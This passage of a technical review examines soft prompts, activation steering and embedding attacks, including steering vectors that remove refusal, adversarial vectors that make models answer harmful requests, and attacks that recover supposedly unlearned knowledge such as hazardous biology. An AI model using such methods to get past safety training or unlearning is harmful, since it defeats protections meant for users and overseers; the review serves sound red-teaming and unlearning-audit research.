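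That comparison is weaker evidence about reading comprehension than it seems. The two figures add up to 100, and about 62 per cent of the answers in BoolQ are "yes", so the soft prompt may simply have switched the model from always answering "no" to always answering "yes". If so, the soft prompt learned very little, but PEZ looks worse, because it failed to find tokens that would change even a constant answer. Patel and colleagues take the result as a sign that PEZ did not converge.

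PEZ is still used for comparison. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) re-implemented it for image classification as the baseline for text prompts found by gradient descent.

The search can also work without gradients. In *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) choose a vector, round it to real tokens, run the model on them and score the output. A general-purpose optimiser uses the scores to choose the next vector. Because each vector is rounded before scoring, rounding can't lower the final prompt's score. The vectors can come from a different, smaller model, so the method needs only black-box access to the target model. The researchers found four-token prompts that made Stable Diffusion draw a chosen kind of object.

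This method takes many attempts because the score is the same everywhere within a cell, apart from the randomness of the output, so it doesn't show which direction is better until the search crosses a boundary. Maus and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 prompts for most image tasks and 10,000 for the hardest, even though the prompts were only four tokens long.

### Mixing tokens by probability

A different approach avoids choosing a token until the end. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position, and optimise the probabilities. The input vector at a position is then an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

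input vector = π₁e₁ + π₂e₂ + … + π_V e_V.

If one token has a probability of 1, the mixture is exactly that token's embedding. Otherwise, it matches no token. To push the mixtures towards single tokens, the method adds random noise to the scores that determine the probabilities, then divides the result by a number called the temperature. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token at a time, and which token that is varies with the noise. After the optimisation, the method draws real tokens from the probabilities and tests them.

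In the two-dimensional example, a mixture of 60 per cent (0, 0) and 40 per cent (1, 1) gives the vector (0.4, 0.4). Rounding this vector always gives (0, 0), but drawing from the probabilities gives (1, 1) four times in ten, so a few draws would probably find the token that works.

Other mixtures can give the same vector. A mixture of 40 per cent (1, 0), 40 per cent (0, 1) and 20 per cent (0, 0) also gives (0.4, 0.4), but drawing from it never produces (1, 1). The network receives the same input from both mixtures, so the loss is the same for both. Real models have far more token probabilities than vector coordinates. GPT-2 Large has 50,257 tokens and vectors of 1,280 numbers, so many mixtures can give the same vector. Khashabi and colleagues make the related point that a search over word probabilities is really a search over embeddings and has the same problems. Low temperatures help because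 they keep the mixtures close to single tokens, but they also make the gradient less smooth, and a smooth gradient was the reason for using mixtures.

Guo and colleagues tested the method, called GBDA, on classifiers. They tried to change each text so that the classifier mislabelled it, while keeping the text fluent and preserving its meaning. They therefore added two terms to the loss, one for fluency, measured with a language model, and one for similarity in meaning to the original. On AGNews, GBDA reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 94.2 to 2.5 per cent, compared with 10.6 per cent for an earlier method that replaced words without using gradients. One can also draw many texts from the same probabilities and try them on another model.

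GBDA was also one of the two search methods that did badly when Carlini and colleagues tested them on cases with known solutions. The results probably differ because the tasks do. Many small changes to a news story will confuse a classifier, and the search starts from the story itself. In Carlini and colleagues' test, working prompts were very rare, so a mixture that lowered the loss was much less likely to lead to one.

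### Penalising distance

Another approach is to leave the soft prompt free but penalize its distance from the nearest token, so that it might end up close enough to round safely. This doesn't help in the two-dimensional example. The soft prompt works within 0.2 of (0.4, 0.4), and the point of that region closest to (0, 0) is about (0.26, 0.26), which is still 0.37 away from the token. A mild penalty moves the soft prompt there, and rounding it fails as before. A stronger one moves it all the way to (0, 0), where it fails even before rounding. The penalty only succeeds if a working token is nearby, and here it pulls the soft prompt away from (1, 1).

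The distance term in *Prompt Waywardness* is a penalty of this kind, except that it pulls the soft prompt towards one chosen text instead of towards whatever tokens are nearest. When Khashabi and colleagues increased its weight γ from 0 to 0.03 on SST-2 and AGNews, the overlap with that text approached 100 per cent and accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent. The soft prompts still worked because of the small remaining difference between their vectors and the embeddings of an unrelated text, and rounding removes that difference. A short distance to the nearest tokens is therefore no evidence that rounding will preserve the behaviour, which has to be checked by running the model on the rounded text.

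The penalty can pull a soft prompt towards text already known to be relevant. Bulat and colleagues did this with prompts that people had written for the task, an approach that Patel and colleagues describe as reasonably effective. But it requires a good human-written prompt, and soft prompts would be most informative for behaviours that nobody knows how to put into words.

Another kind of penalty favors soft prompts that round to readable text. Khashabi and colleagues expect problems with this too, because a soft prompt can do the task and still satisfy the penalty by rounding to a fluent sentence about something else. Searching over real tokens avoids this mismatch because the model receives the same text that the reader sees.

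Patel and colleagues tried this with RLPrompt, a method that trains a small network to propose prompts of real tokens and rewards it when the prompts work. They also rewarded low perplexity, meaning text that a larger language model could easily predict. On SST-2, prompts of five tokens reached 81 per cent accuracy without the readability reward and 71 per cent with a small one. When only readability counted, accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The more readable prompts contained more common English words, but these had nothing to do with film reviews and, for some reason, mostly came from computing.

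So rounding is only one reason why optimised prompts make no sense. A prompt of real tokens can work without meaning anything to a reader, and in this experiment, making the prompt look more like language reduced its accuracy without making it clearer. But DistilGPT2, which classified the reviews, is very small, and a model trained to follow instructions might respond better to sensible text.

### Having the model describe the vectors

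A soft prompt might have a meaning that the nearest tokens don't reveal. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025) introduces InSPEcT, a method that uses the model itself to look for this meaning. InSPEcT runs the model on the soft prompt and copies its internal vectors at one layer. It then runs the model on a second text, which lists descriptions of a few other tasks and ends with a row of placeholders. At the placeholders, it replaces the internal vectors with the copied ones. The model then continues the list with a description of the soft prompt.

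The researchers trained soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors on the datasets from *Prompt Waywardness*, leaving out TREC because accuracy was again low. They used three Llama chat models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. For a soft prompt trained on SST-2, a typical good description was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The best descriptions named every class in the task and shared most of their words with the researchers' own descriptions. Soft prompts that did their task better produced better descriptions, and so did longer ones.

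The nearest tokens to a soft prompt can be a line of code while the model's later layers represent something like the task. This fits what Khashabi and colleagues found, because it places the meaning in what the network computes from the vectors rather than in their position among the tokens. It is not very surprising, though, that class names such as "positive" and "negative" turn up in the descriptions, because training had pushed these soft prompts to make the model output those words.

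A second experiment is harder to explain away. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. A known flaw is that certain words tend to go with certain answers. Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and had the model list the features it would use for the task. When the description contained one of these words, the model tended to give the associated answer too often for sentences with that word, but there was no such bias on average when the description contained none of them. A developer could use such a description to spot a shortcut that the nearest tokens would not reveal.

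A text description of a soft prompt can't be used as a prompt itself. Ramati and colleagues state that their descriptions do not replace the soft prompt and don't necessarily make the model answer with the class labels. The description for SST-2, for example, summarises the task in nine words, but the soft prompt may also contain whatever made the model answer in the right format and decide borderline cases as the training data did.

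*Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization*, on the same personal project page as the conciseness example, restricts training so that the soft prompt produces internal activations like those of ordinary text. The model can then describe the soft prompt in many different ways, including as real authors and invented narrators whose style matches the behaviour. According to the page, "no single verbalization captures the full behavior."

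## If no prompt produces an internal state, is the behaviour out of reach too?

A soft prompt changes what enters the network, but someone with white-box access can also change the vectors that the network computes later on. In activation steering, they add a vector to these internal activations while the model runs. If r is the activation at some position, the model continues from

r̃ = r + λ × v,

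where v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. A common way to get v is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Removing a vector for refusal can make a safety-trained model answer requests that it would otherwise decline.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no text can put a model in the same internal state as steering does. This doesn't rule out text producing the steered behaviour, and their measurements include many cases where text does about as well as steering.

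### Every prompt has its own internal state

The proof builds on a theorem about ordinary prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give a transformer different activations at the last position. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output. "Almost surely" means that the random weights from which training starts have zero probability of leading to identical activations.

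For two prompts s and s′, let

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between their activations when the model has weights θ. The prompts collide wherever h is zero. Transformers consist of smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, which makes h real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. One example of weights that separate the two prompts therefore rules out the first possibility, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. Randomly drawn starting weights then miss the collisions with probability one. Training preserves this, because gradient descent can stretch and bend the distribution of weights but can't squeeze it onto a set without volume. Since only finitely many prompts fit into the context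 window, the result holds for all pairs at once.

Someone could still build an exception on purpose. If two tokens had exactly the same embedding, swapping them would change nothing.

The researchers also looked for collisions in trained models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. For Gemma-3-1B this gave about 343 billion pairs, none of which collided.

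If no two prompts share an activation, the activation identifies the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, uses this to recover a prompt from one layer's activations at every position. The activation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SipIt can recover the tokens in order. It tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V trials, compared with V^T for a search over whole prompts. SipIt still recovers the prompt if the errors in the activations are less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

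On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in 28 seconds on average. It uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first, and trying them in random order took over an hour. PEZ, Wen and colleagues' method for finding hard prompts, recovered none.

### Why steering misses every prompt

Injectivity does not imply surjectivity, which would require every possible activation to come from some prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the steered activations.

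The easiest case is a steering vector v drawn at random from a continuous distribution. With λ = 1, the steered activation r + v equals another prompt's activation r′ only if v is exactly r′ − r, and the probability of drawing any given vector is zero. There is one such vector for each prompt and position. Prompts are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and countably many zero probabilities add up to zero, so the steered activation almost surely matches no other prompt's activation. For the same reason, a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction.

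Steering vectors in practice are not random draws. A difference of averages depends on the same weights as the activations themselves, so it might conceivably always lead from one prompt's activation to another's. To exclude this, Mishra and colleagues return to the argument about real-analytic functions, with the collision function

g(θ) = ‖r′(θ) − (r(θ) + v(θ))‖².

Averages and differences of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so it is enough to find one choice of weights for which g is not zero. For a steered activation at position i and a prompt of a different length k, the proof sets everything in the network to zero except two position vectors, P_i and P_k. The steered activation is then P_i + v, where v is a combination of P_i and P_k that depends on how many prompts in each contrasting set have length i or k. This sum equals P_k only if all prompts in the first set have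 length k and all those in the second have length i. Real sets contain prompts of various lengths, so g is positive for these weights, and collisions have probability zero. Other constructions cover prompts of equal length.

The proof assumes that prompt lengths vary and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Taken literally, the second condition fails for many chat models, whose template puts the same marker at the start of every prompt. The proof can probably be repaired, because a contribution that is the same in both sets cancels when one set's average is subtracted from the other's.

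An adversary could also choose v to be exactly r′ − r, so that one steered activation matches a real prompt's activation. But steering adds the same vector at the next position, where the steered and real activations almost surely differ. The theorem doesn't cover an adversary who picks a new vector at every position. That adversary could copy in all the activations of another prompt of the same length.

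### Looking for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested the theorem on three small chat models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B). They used one vector that suppresses refusal and one that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each.

SipIt recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time when given steered activations. The researchers then took the nearest token to the steered activation at each position. This mostly gave back the original prompt, and running that prompt produced the unsteered reply. Stronger steering did not bring the activations closer to any other tokens.

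The failure at the first token is less informative than it may seem. An activation at the first position depends on only one token, so Llama has 128,256 possible activations there, and adding a sizeable vector was very unlikely to produce another of them. SipIt also assumes that the unknown prompt is as long as the original. A longer prompt, with extra text before the request, could in principle come closer to the modified activations at later positions.

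The researchers tested longer prompts by putting up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the test request. With 32 to 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B began to comply with requests that it had refused. However, its activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as the number of examples rose. This suggests that the examples did not work in the same way as steering. In the other two models, the distances did not shrink either, although they hardly grew.

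Another attempt separates behaviour from internal state even more clearly. The researchers showed Llama-3.2-1B a reply it had written under steering and told it to copy the text. The model copied it word for word, but its activations over the copied text still did not match the steered ones. However, copying draws no new information out of the model, because the reply was already in the prompt.

They also tried prefixes of 1 to 15 free vectors, but these did not reproduce the steered replies. The theorem doesn't apply to free vectors, and a failed search is a more likely explanation than a real limit. Kuratov and colleagues got the base version of the same model to reproduce 512 tokens from a single vector.

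### Why a different state can give the same behaviour

Mishra and colleagues ask whether a prompt can produce steered "activation states" in one version of their abstract and steered "behavior" in another. The theorem resolves only the question about activation states.

Suppose someone steers a model with a random vector a billion times shorter than the activation it is added to. By the theorem, almost surely no prompt produces the resulting state. But unless two tokens were almost tied for first place, the model's greedy output would be the same as without steering, so the original prompt would produce the "steered" behaviour too. The proof applies equally to a change that has no effect on behaviour and to one that removes refusal, so it doesn't show which behaviours text can produce.

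Different internal states can produce the same behaviour. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" almost surely leave a model in different states, but a competent model answers "Paris" to both. So even if no prompt produces a particular state, a prompt may still produce the same behaviour through a different one.

Comparing output probabilities instead of activations doesn't help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity theorem to next-token probabilities, so two different prompts almost surely never give exactly the same probabilities either. A useful test has to ignore small differences, as greedy decoding does.

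Experiments on activations suggest that many different states lead to the same output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found regions where small changes to the activations hardly affect the output, though it changes abruptly at their borders. Similar prompts tended to lie in the same region. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) found that altering a steering vector in directions at right angles to it left its effect nearly unchanged. If several steered states produce the same behaviour, failing to match a particular one with a prompt is weak evidence that no prompt can produce the behaviour.

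### How often text does as well as steering

The best evidence on behaviour in the paper by Mishra and colleagues is a comparison between steering and one simple text attack. They ran both on 572 harmful requests and counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals. The last model in the table is a version of Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training, a defence that trains the model to behave safely while its internal activations are disturbed.

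| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.498 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.161 | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

In five of the seven models, the two success rates are within about six percentage points of each other. The theorem applies to all seven models, but text still got these five to stop refusing. Phrase matching is a crude measure, and the high scores without any attack suggest that it overcounts successes. It also can't show whether text and steering produced equally useful answers. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that text can't produce a behaviour whenever it can't produce the steered state.

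In the last row, by contrast, the extra training cut the text attack's success rate from 93 per cent of requests to zero. Steering succeeded on 99 per cent before the training and still succeeded on 91 per cent, or about 520 requests, afterwards. A developer who judged this model by steering alone would have missed a large improvement against that text attack.

The attack failed in all 572 attempts, which is good evidence that it would rarely work on similar requests. If those attempts were a random sample, its true success rate would be below about 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But this is one fixed attack, and Mishra and colleagues did not run a stronger prompt search, such as GCG, on this model in the comparison. The gap between everything text can do and everything steering can do may therefore be smaller than this comparison suggests.

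Hu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, from a steered model's outputs to text that would explain them. They steered models towards a favourite animal and had them continue sequences of numbers. They then searched for the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) that made these numbers as likely as possible. Their method optimises a soft prompt, has the model put it into words, and builds the text from the sentences that fit the numbers best.

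When a written instruction had created the preference in Qwen2.5-7B, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When steering had created it, the recovered prompt named the right animal much less often. In about a third of the steered runs, the search evaluated a prompt that named the animal but selected another with a lower loss.

Text can easily produce the preference itself, since the instructions that Hu and colleagues wrote for the first experiment made the model name the intended animal 98 per cent of the time. But steering also left traces in the numbers, and a prompt that names the animal may not reproduce them well. Hu and colleagues suggest that prompts are less expressive than changes to the whole model, so a prompt can capture such changes only with some loss. Whether text can reproduce the steered behaviour therefore depends on whether that behaviour includes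 the traces as well as the preference.

### What a proof about behaviour would need

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover quantisation, in which a computer stores each number with only a few bits, because the proof treats weights and activations as real numbers of unlimited precision. They repeated the experiments on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B and got similar results.

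The injectivity theorem makes the same idealisation, and it can't hold exactly on a real computer for sufficiently long prompts. A 16-bit vector in Llama-3.2-1B has only enough bits to specify about 1,931 tokens, so some longer prompts must share a final activation. This doesn't mean that anyone could find such a pair, or that a steered activation would match a prompt. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions among his sampled prompts at full precision or with 8-bit activations, and a small number with 4-bit activations. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in models with 4-bit weights. These results are compatible because rounding the activations can merge two nearby states directly, while rounding the weights only changes how the model computes them.

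Mishra and colleagues also leave for future work whether a prompt can produce activations within some tolerance of a steered state. This would be more informative than testing for exact equality, because if the activations were close enough to fall in the same stable region, the model would probably give the same next token. A large distance would not rule the behaviour out, though, since the in-context examples changed Llama's behaviour while moving its activations further away.

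A behaviour is out of reach for prompts of at most k tokens only if such prompts can produce none of the internal states that lead to it. Mishra and colleagues prove that the steered state, which is one of these, almost surely can't be produced by such prompts. But the states that lead to a behaviour usually include whole regions, since small changes to a state rarely affect a greedy output, and some prompt may produce a state in one of those regions. This is possible even though the states that prompts can produce have no volume, just as fractions take up no length on the number line but every interval contains some.

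Genewein and colleagues could check all 64 prefixes for their coin-flip network one by one. Proving that a behaviour is out of reach for a language model would require a bound on the outputs that holds for all V^k prompts of k tokens, where V is the vocabulary size. If the behaviour were an exact reply, k would also have to be too small for the prompt to contain that reply.

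## What does a successful embedding attack show about a model?

Developers cannot try every prompt, so they attack a model to look for failures in its safety training or unlearning. Unlearning means editing a trained model so that it no longer holds or gives out certain information. Embedding attacks are appealing for this kind of audit because they are fast and rarely fail. However, a forbidden answer may have come from the vector rather than the model, since the cramming experiments showed that a free vector can carry a lot of information into the model.

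### One vector for hundreds of requests

Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open models using 520 harmful requests. They placed 1, 5 or 20 free vectors after each request and optimised them to make the model begin its reply affirmatively. In their most informative test, they optimised one shared soft prompt on 130 of the requests and tried it on the other 390. The table gives the results for a single vector. They checked the replies every ten steps of the optimisation, and the middle column counts a request as a success if the attack succeeded at any check.

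| Model | Success at any check | Success with the final vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 98.5% | 89.7% |
| LlamaGuard | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| Mistral | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Vicuna | 97.7% | 83.8% |

The optimisation never used the 390 test requests, and its targets contained no harmful detail, so any detail in the replies came from the model. The shared soft prompt must have worked by weakening refusal in general. It also took fewer steps than fine-tuning to reach the same success rate. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps gave a success rate of 88.8 per cent on the same kind of split. The soft prompt matched that after 30 steps and reached 93.6 per cent after 90.

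The success rates probably overstate the effect of the vectors. The paper's tables don't give success rates without the attack, which matters most for Mistral, because the version tested was a base model without safety training. According to an appendix, the researchers generated each reply after the request, the vectors and the affirmative opening. If they supplied that opening, the opening may have caused some of the compliance. A reply could also count as a success without being correct or useful, because the test looked for refusal phrases. A separate classifier found significantly more toxic language under attack in three of the models, but not in Vicuna.

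### Answers from a model that should have forgotten them

The same researchers then attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 55 questions about the books with GPT-4's help. Ordinary Llama 2 answered 19 correctly, and the modified version answered two. As the attack's targets, they used openings that did not contain the answer, such as a sentence that stops just before naming the village.

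The best attack used one vector for all the questions and recovered 17 answers, or 30.9 per cent. A single vector trained on about a quarter of the questions also elicited correct answers to 12 of the other 42, or 28.6 per cent. This is hard to explain unless the model still contained the information. The vector was not trained on those 12 answers, and a model without information about the Harry Potter books would be unlikely to produce "Hogsmeade" or "Aragog".

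The attack was less effective with more vectors, and a separate soft prompt for each question did worse than a shared one. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: with more freedom, the optimisation gets the model to produce the affirmative opening in ways that don't help it answer.

The attacked model answered 17 questions and the original model 19, but the attacked model had many more chances, so the scores do not show that the attack restored nearly all of the lost ability. The original model had one attempt at each question, while the attacked model had 100, one for each step of the optimisation. At each of those steps, the researchers also read off what the intermediate layers would have output, and they counted a question as answered if the right name appeared anywhere. Using only the final layer, the best attack recovered 14 answers.

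Sampling 100 replies to each question, with no attack, gave a success rate of 27.8 per cent, so repetition accounts for much of the gain. Single attempts also improved, from an average of 3.6 per cent correct with sampling to 9.7 per cent with the embedding attack when it triggered the affirmative opening. Sampling gives cleaner evidence than the attack that the information had survived, because it adds nothing to the input.

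Their results on TOFU are harder to interpret. TOFU is a set of questions about invented authors, so a model can know about them only if it was trained on the set. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 on these authors, made it unlearn some of them, and attacked it. The word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from below 0.3 to about 0.5, and to 0.52 on questions that weren't used to optimise the attack. But an answer can share many words with the correct one by restating the question. The paper doesn't report the same attack on a Llama 2 that was never trained on these authors, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from remembered facts.

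### Answers that the model never knew

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack with questions about particular authors. It worked as well on models that had never been trained on text about those authors as on models that had. They propose auditing unlearning by comparing how hard it is to extract an answer before and after, since extraction should become harder if the unlearning worked.

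They measured difficulty by the number of free vectors needed. For each TOFU question, they put one vector after the question and optimised it for up to 3,000 steps to make the model output the correct answer. If this failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. They tested two models, each in its original form, after fine-tuning on TOFU's fictional authors, and after seven methods had each been used to make the fine-tuned model unlearn some of those authors.

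| Version of the model | Vectors needed, Llama 2 | Vectors needed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on the authors | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, by seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

About three vectors were enough in every case, and no two versions of a model differed significantly. With 10,000 steps, one or two vectors produced every answer.

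Doubling the number of vectors is a coarse measure, and the standard deviations were about as large as the averages. A finer measure might still detect a difference, even though this one found no significant difference. The researchers tried to find one by training a classifier to distinguish vectors optimised for the untouched model from vectors optimised for the fine-tuned one. The classifier could fit those examples, but its results on vectors from the unlearned models were inconclusive.

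The objection doesn't depend on the exact averages, because the untouched model produced facts about fictional people who were absent from its training data. Those facts must have come from the vectors. The optimisation used the correct answer as its target, so gradient descent adjusted the vectors until they supplied whatever the model was missing. Writing the answer into a text prompt and asking the model to repeat it does the same thing more openly.

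To show how much information a vector can supply, Chen and colleagues also made Llama models output random strings. One vector could force 150 random characters, and ten could force over 400. The paper sometimes calls these "tokens", but the experiment counts characters. The researchers drew each character from 94 possibilities, so specifying one takes log₂ 94, or about 6.55 bits, and specifying 150 takes about 980 bits. A 50-token answer with four bits of surprisal per token takes only 200 bits. A vector that can force the random string can therefore carry enough information to specify several such answers, even if the model supplies only the grammar.

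*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, draws too broad a conclusion from the paper when it cites it as showing that soft-token attacks are too powerful for auditing and can generate knowledge the model has never seen. That is true of an attack that optimises a separate soft prompt for each known answer, but it doesn't apply to the Harry Potter result on unseen questions, where the optimisation had no answers to put into the vector. The conclusion that the information had survived was also right in that case, since Chen and colleagues extracted everything they tested for from the same unlearned model by using a chat format and rewording the questions by hand.

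### What an audit has to control for

Whether a success is evidence that a model still holds some information depends on the ratio

P(success | the information is still there) / P(success | the information is gone).

If the attack can produce the answer on its own, its probability of success is close to one whether or not the model retains the information. The ratio of the two probabilities is then also close to one, so a success barely changes an auditor's estimate. Suppose instead that an attack succeeds on 90 per cent of models that retain the information and 30 per cent of models that don't. After a success, an auditor who started with a 50 per cent estimate that the information was still there should raise it to 75 per cent.

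The most direct way to estimate the denominator is to run the same attack, with the same number of steps and attempts, on a model that was not trained on the data. This is easy for invented facts such as those in TOFU, but much harder for Harry Potter, because any model of similar ability trained on internet text will have been trained on text about him. In that case, an auditor could make up questions of the same form, with made-up answers, and measure how often the attack produces those answers by chance.

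Testing a shared soft prompt on unseen questions prevents the optimisation from storing the answers to those questions, but other information about the test can still leak into the prompt. For instance, if the right option in a multiple-choice test is C more often than chance, the optimisation can produce a soft prompt that makes the model favour C. The training and test questions also need to be about separate facts, or the answer to a training question may reveal the answer to a test question.

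Text prompts need this control too. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) optimised a prefix of real tokens to recover unlearned knowledge about hazardous biology, then tested the base model on the same questions with that prefix. The base model's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. The paper concludes that the prefix injected knowledge. The prefix may also have helped the base model use what it already knew, and the two accuracies are consistent with both explanations. Either way, a 14-point rise in an unlearned model would not show that the unlearning had failed to remove something, since the same prefix can produce a rise of that size in a model that has not undergone unlearning.

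An auditor can also limit the information that the prompt can hold. Let S be the average number of bits by which each of N answers would surprise a model that never saw the data, and let B be the number of bits in the prompt. There are at most 2^B such prompts. If the answers were random draws from that model's predictions, the chance that any one prompt would make it output all of them under greedy decoding is at most

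2^(B − N × S).

A vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 65,536 bits, in principle more than enough to hold 50 answers of 100 bits each. A thousand such answers would take 100,000 bits, so if one vector made the model output them all, the model would almost certainly have supplied part of the information, even if the vector had been optimised on every answer. A prompt of 20 real tokens from the same vocabulary can hold only about 340 bits, or three answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that hard prompts may suit audits better because they are weaker, but say it is unclear whether such attacks could recover specific passages.

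Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses the number of vectors as the measurement itself. His "conditional distance" between a model and a task is

C = the smallest n for which a soft prompt of n vectors brings the loss down to a chosen threshold.

Nordby computes the loss on data not used in the optimisation. Four vectors were enough to make Pythia-70M repeat a single token almost perfectly, reducing the loss from 19.1 to 0.0004. But 64 vectors did not help Pythia-160M predict ordinary text, the task it was trained on. The loss was 2.99 without them and 3.00 with them. Nordby takes this as a sign that the model had no hidden ability to predict text better. The method works best for skills that apply to many inputs. For a handful of facts, a vector is too large a unit, because one or two can hold any of the answers.

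Finally, an audit should include random strings as a baseline. If the attack can make the model output a random string that has more bits of surprisal than the answer, its success on the answer is no evidence that the model knew the answer. This test takes little compute and needs no second model, but it can only show that an attack is too powerful for the audit, not how an attack of suitable strength would perform.

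Some interventions avoid the problem because they contain no information about the answers. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) added Hindi filler text to questions about hazardous biology. A model treated with an unlearning method called ELM then answered 57.3 per cent correctly, so it must have kept much of the knowledge. The same text recovered little from models treated with RMU, another unlearning method.

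Another option is to look for the information inside the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how much information about the deleted data remains in a model's internal representations. In models of up to 7 billion weights, this estimate correlated strongly with the success of attacks that fine-tuned or otherwise altered the model. This suggests that the attacks relied at least partly on information the models had kept, rather than supplying all of it themselves.

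### An upper limit on text attacks

An embedding attack may also be useful as an upper bound on what text attacks could do. Any sequence of real tokens can also be given to the model as embedding vectors, so the best possible embedding attack succeeds at least as often as the best possible text attack of the same length.

But the bound may be too high to be useful. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* when they attacked OpenAI's o1 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The models had to solve arithmetic problems, and the attackers controlled a part of the input that the models were supposed to ignore. They optimised vectors in that part to make the models answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. They then tested the vectors on new problems,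 so success required the models to apply a rule rather than output a stored number.

With enough unrestricted vectors, the success rate quickly approached 100 per cent. The researchers wanted to know whether longer reasoning makes a model more robust, and they couldn't tell from an attack that always succeeds. The optimisation also stretched the vectors to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings. So the researchers shortened the vectors every few steps to the average length of a token's embedding. Under this limit, longer reasoning reduced the success rate in nearly all the tasks, though attacks with enough vectors still worked quite well.

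The researchers suggest that soft tokens could "perhaps" give an upper bound on an attacker's chances. The limit on embedding length weakens that claim in two ways. First, the limit makes the optimisation harder, so the researchers are less confident that the restricted attack was as strong as it could be. Second, the limit excludes tokens whose embeddings are longer than average, which a text prompt could still use. The limit would have to be at least as long as the longest token embedding to cover every text prompt.

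Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared the results of embedding attacks with those of text attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology. They used eight unlearning methods and saved eight versions from each at different points in training, then added one published model. They ran five text attacks on these models and six attacks that tamper with a model's activations or weights, including an embedding attack.

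The paper attributes the attacks' success to the model's own knowledge rather than to forced answers because all the attacks were shared across questions, and the results support this. The test, WMDP-Bio, has four options per question, so guessing scores 0.25. For several of the methods, the table shows the version that best balances forgetting and general ability.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
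|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Tampering often brought accuracy most of the way back to the original model's 0.70 but rarely above it. This is the expected result if the attacks restored suppressed knowledge. If they had brought in the answers from outside, the original model's accuracy would not have been a limit, and the attacks would also have improved the original model by more than one point.

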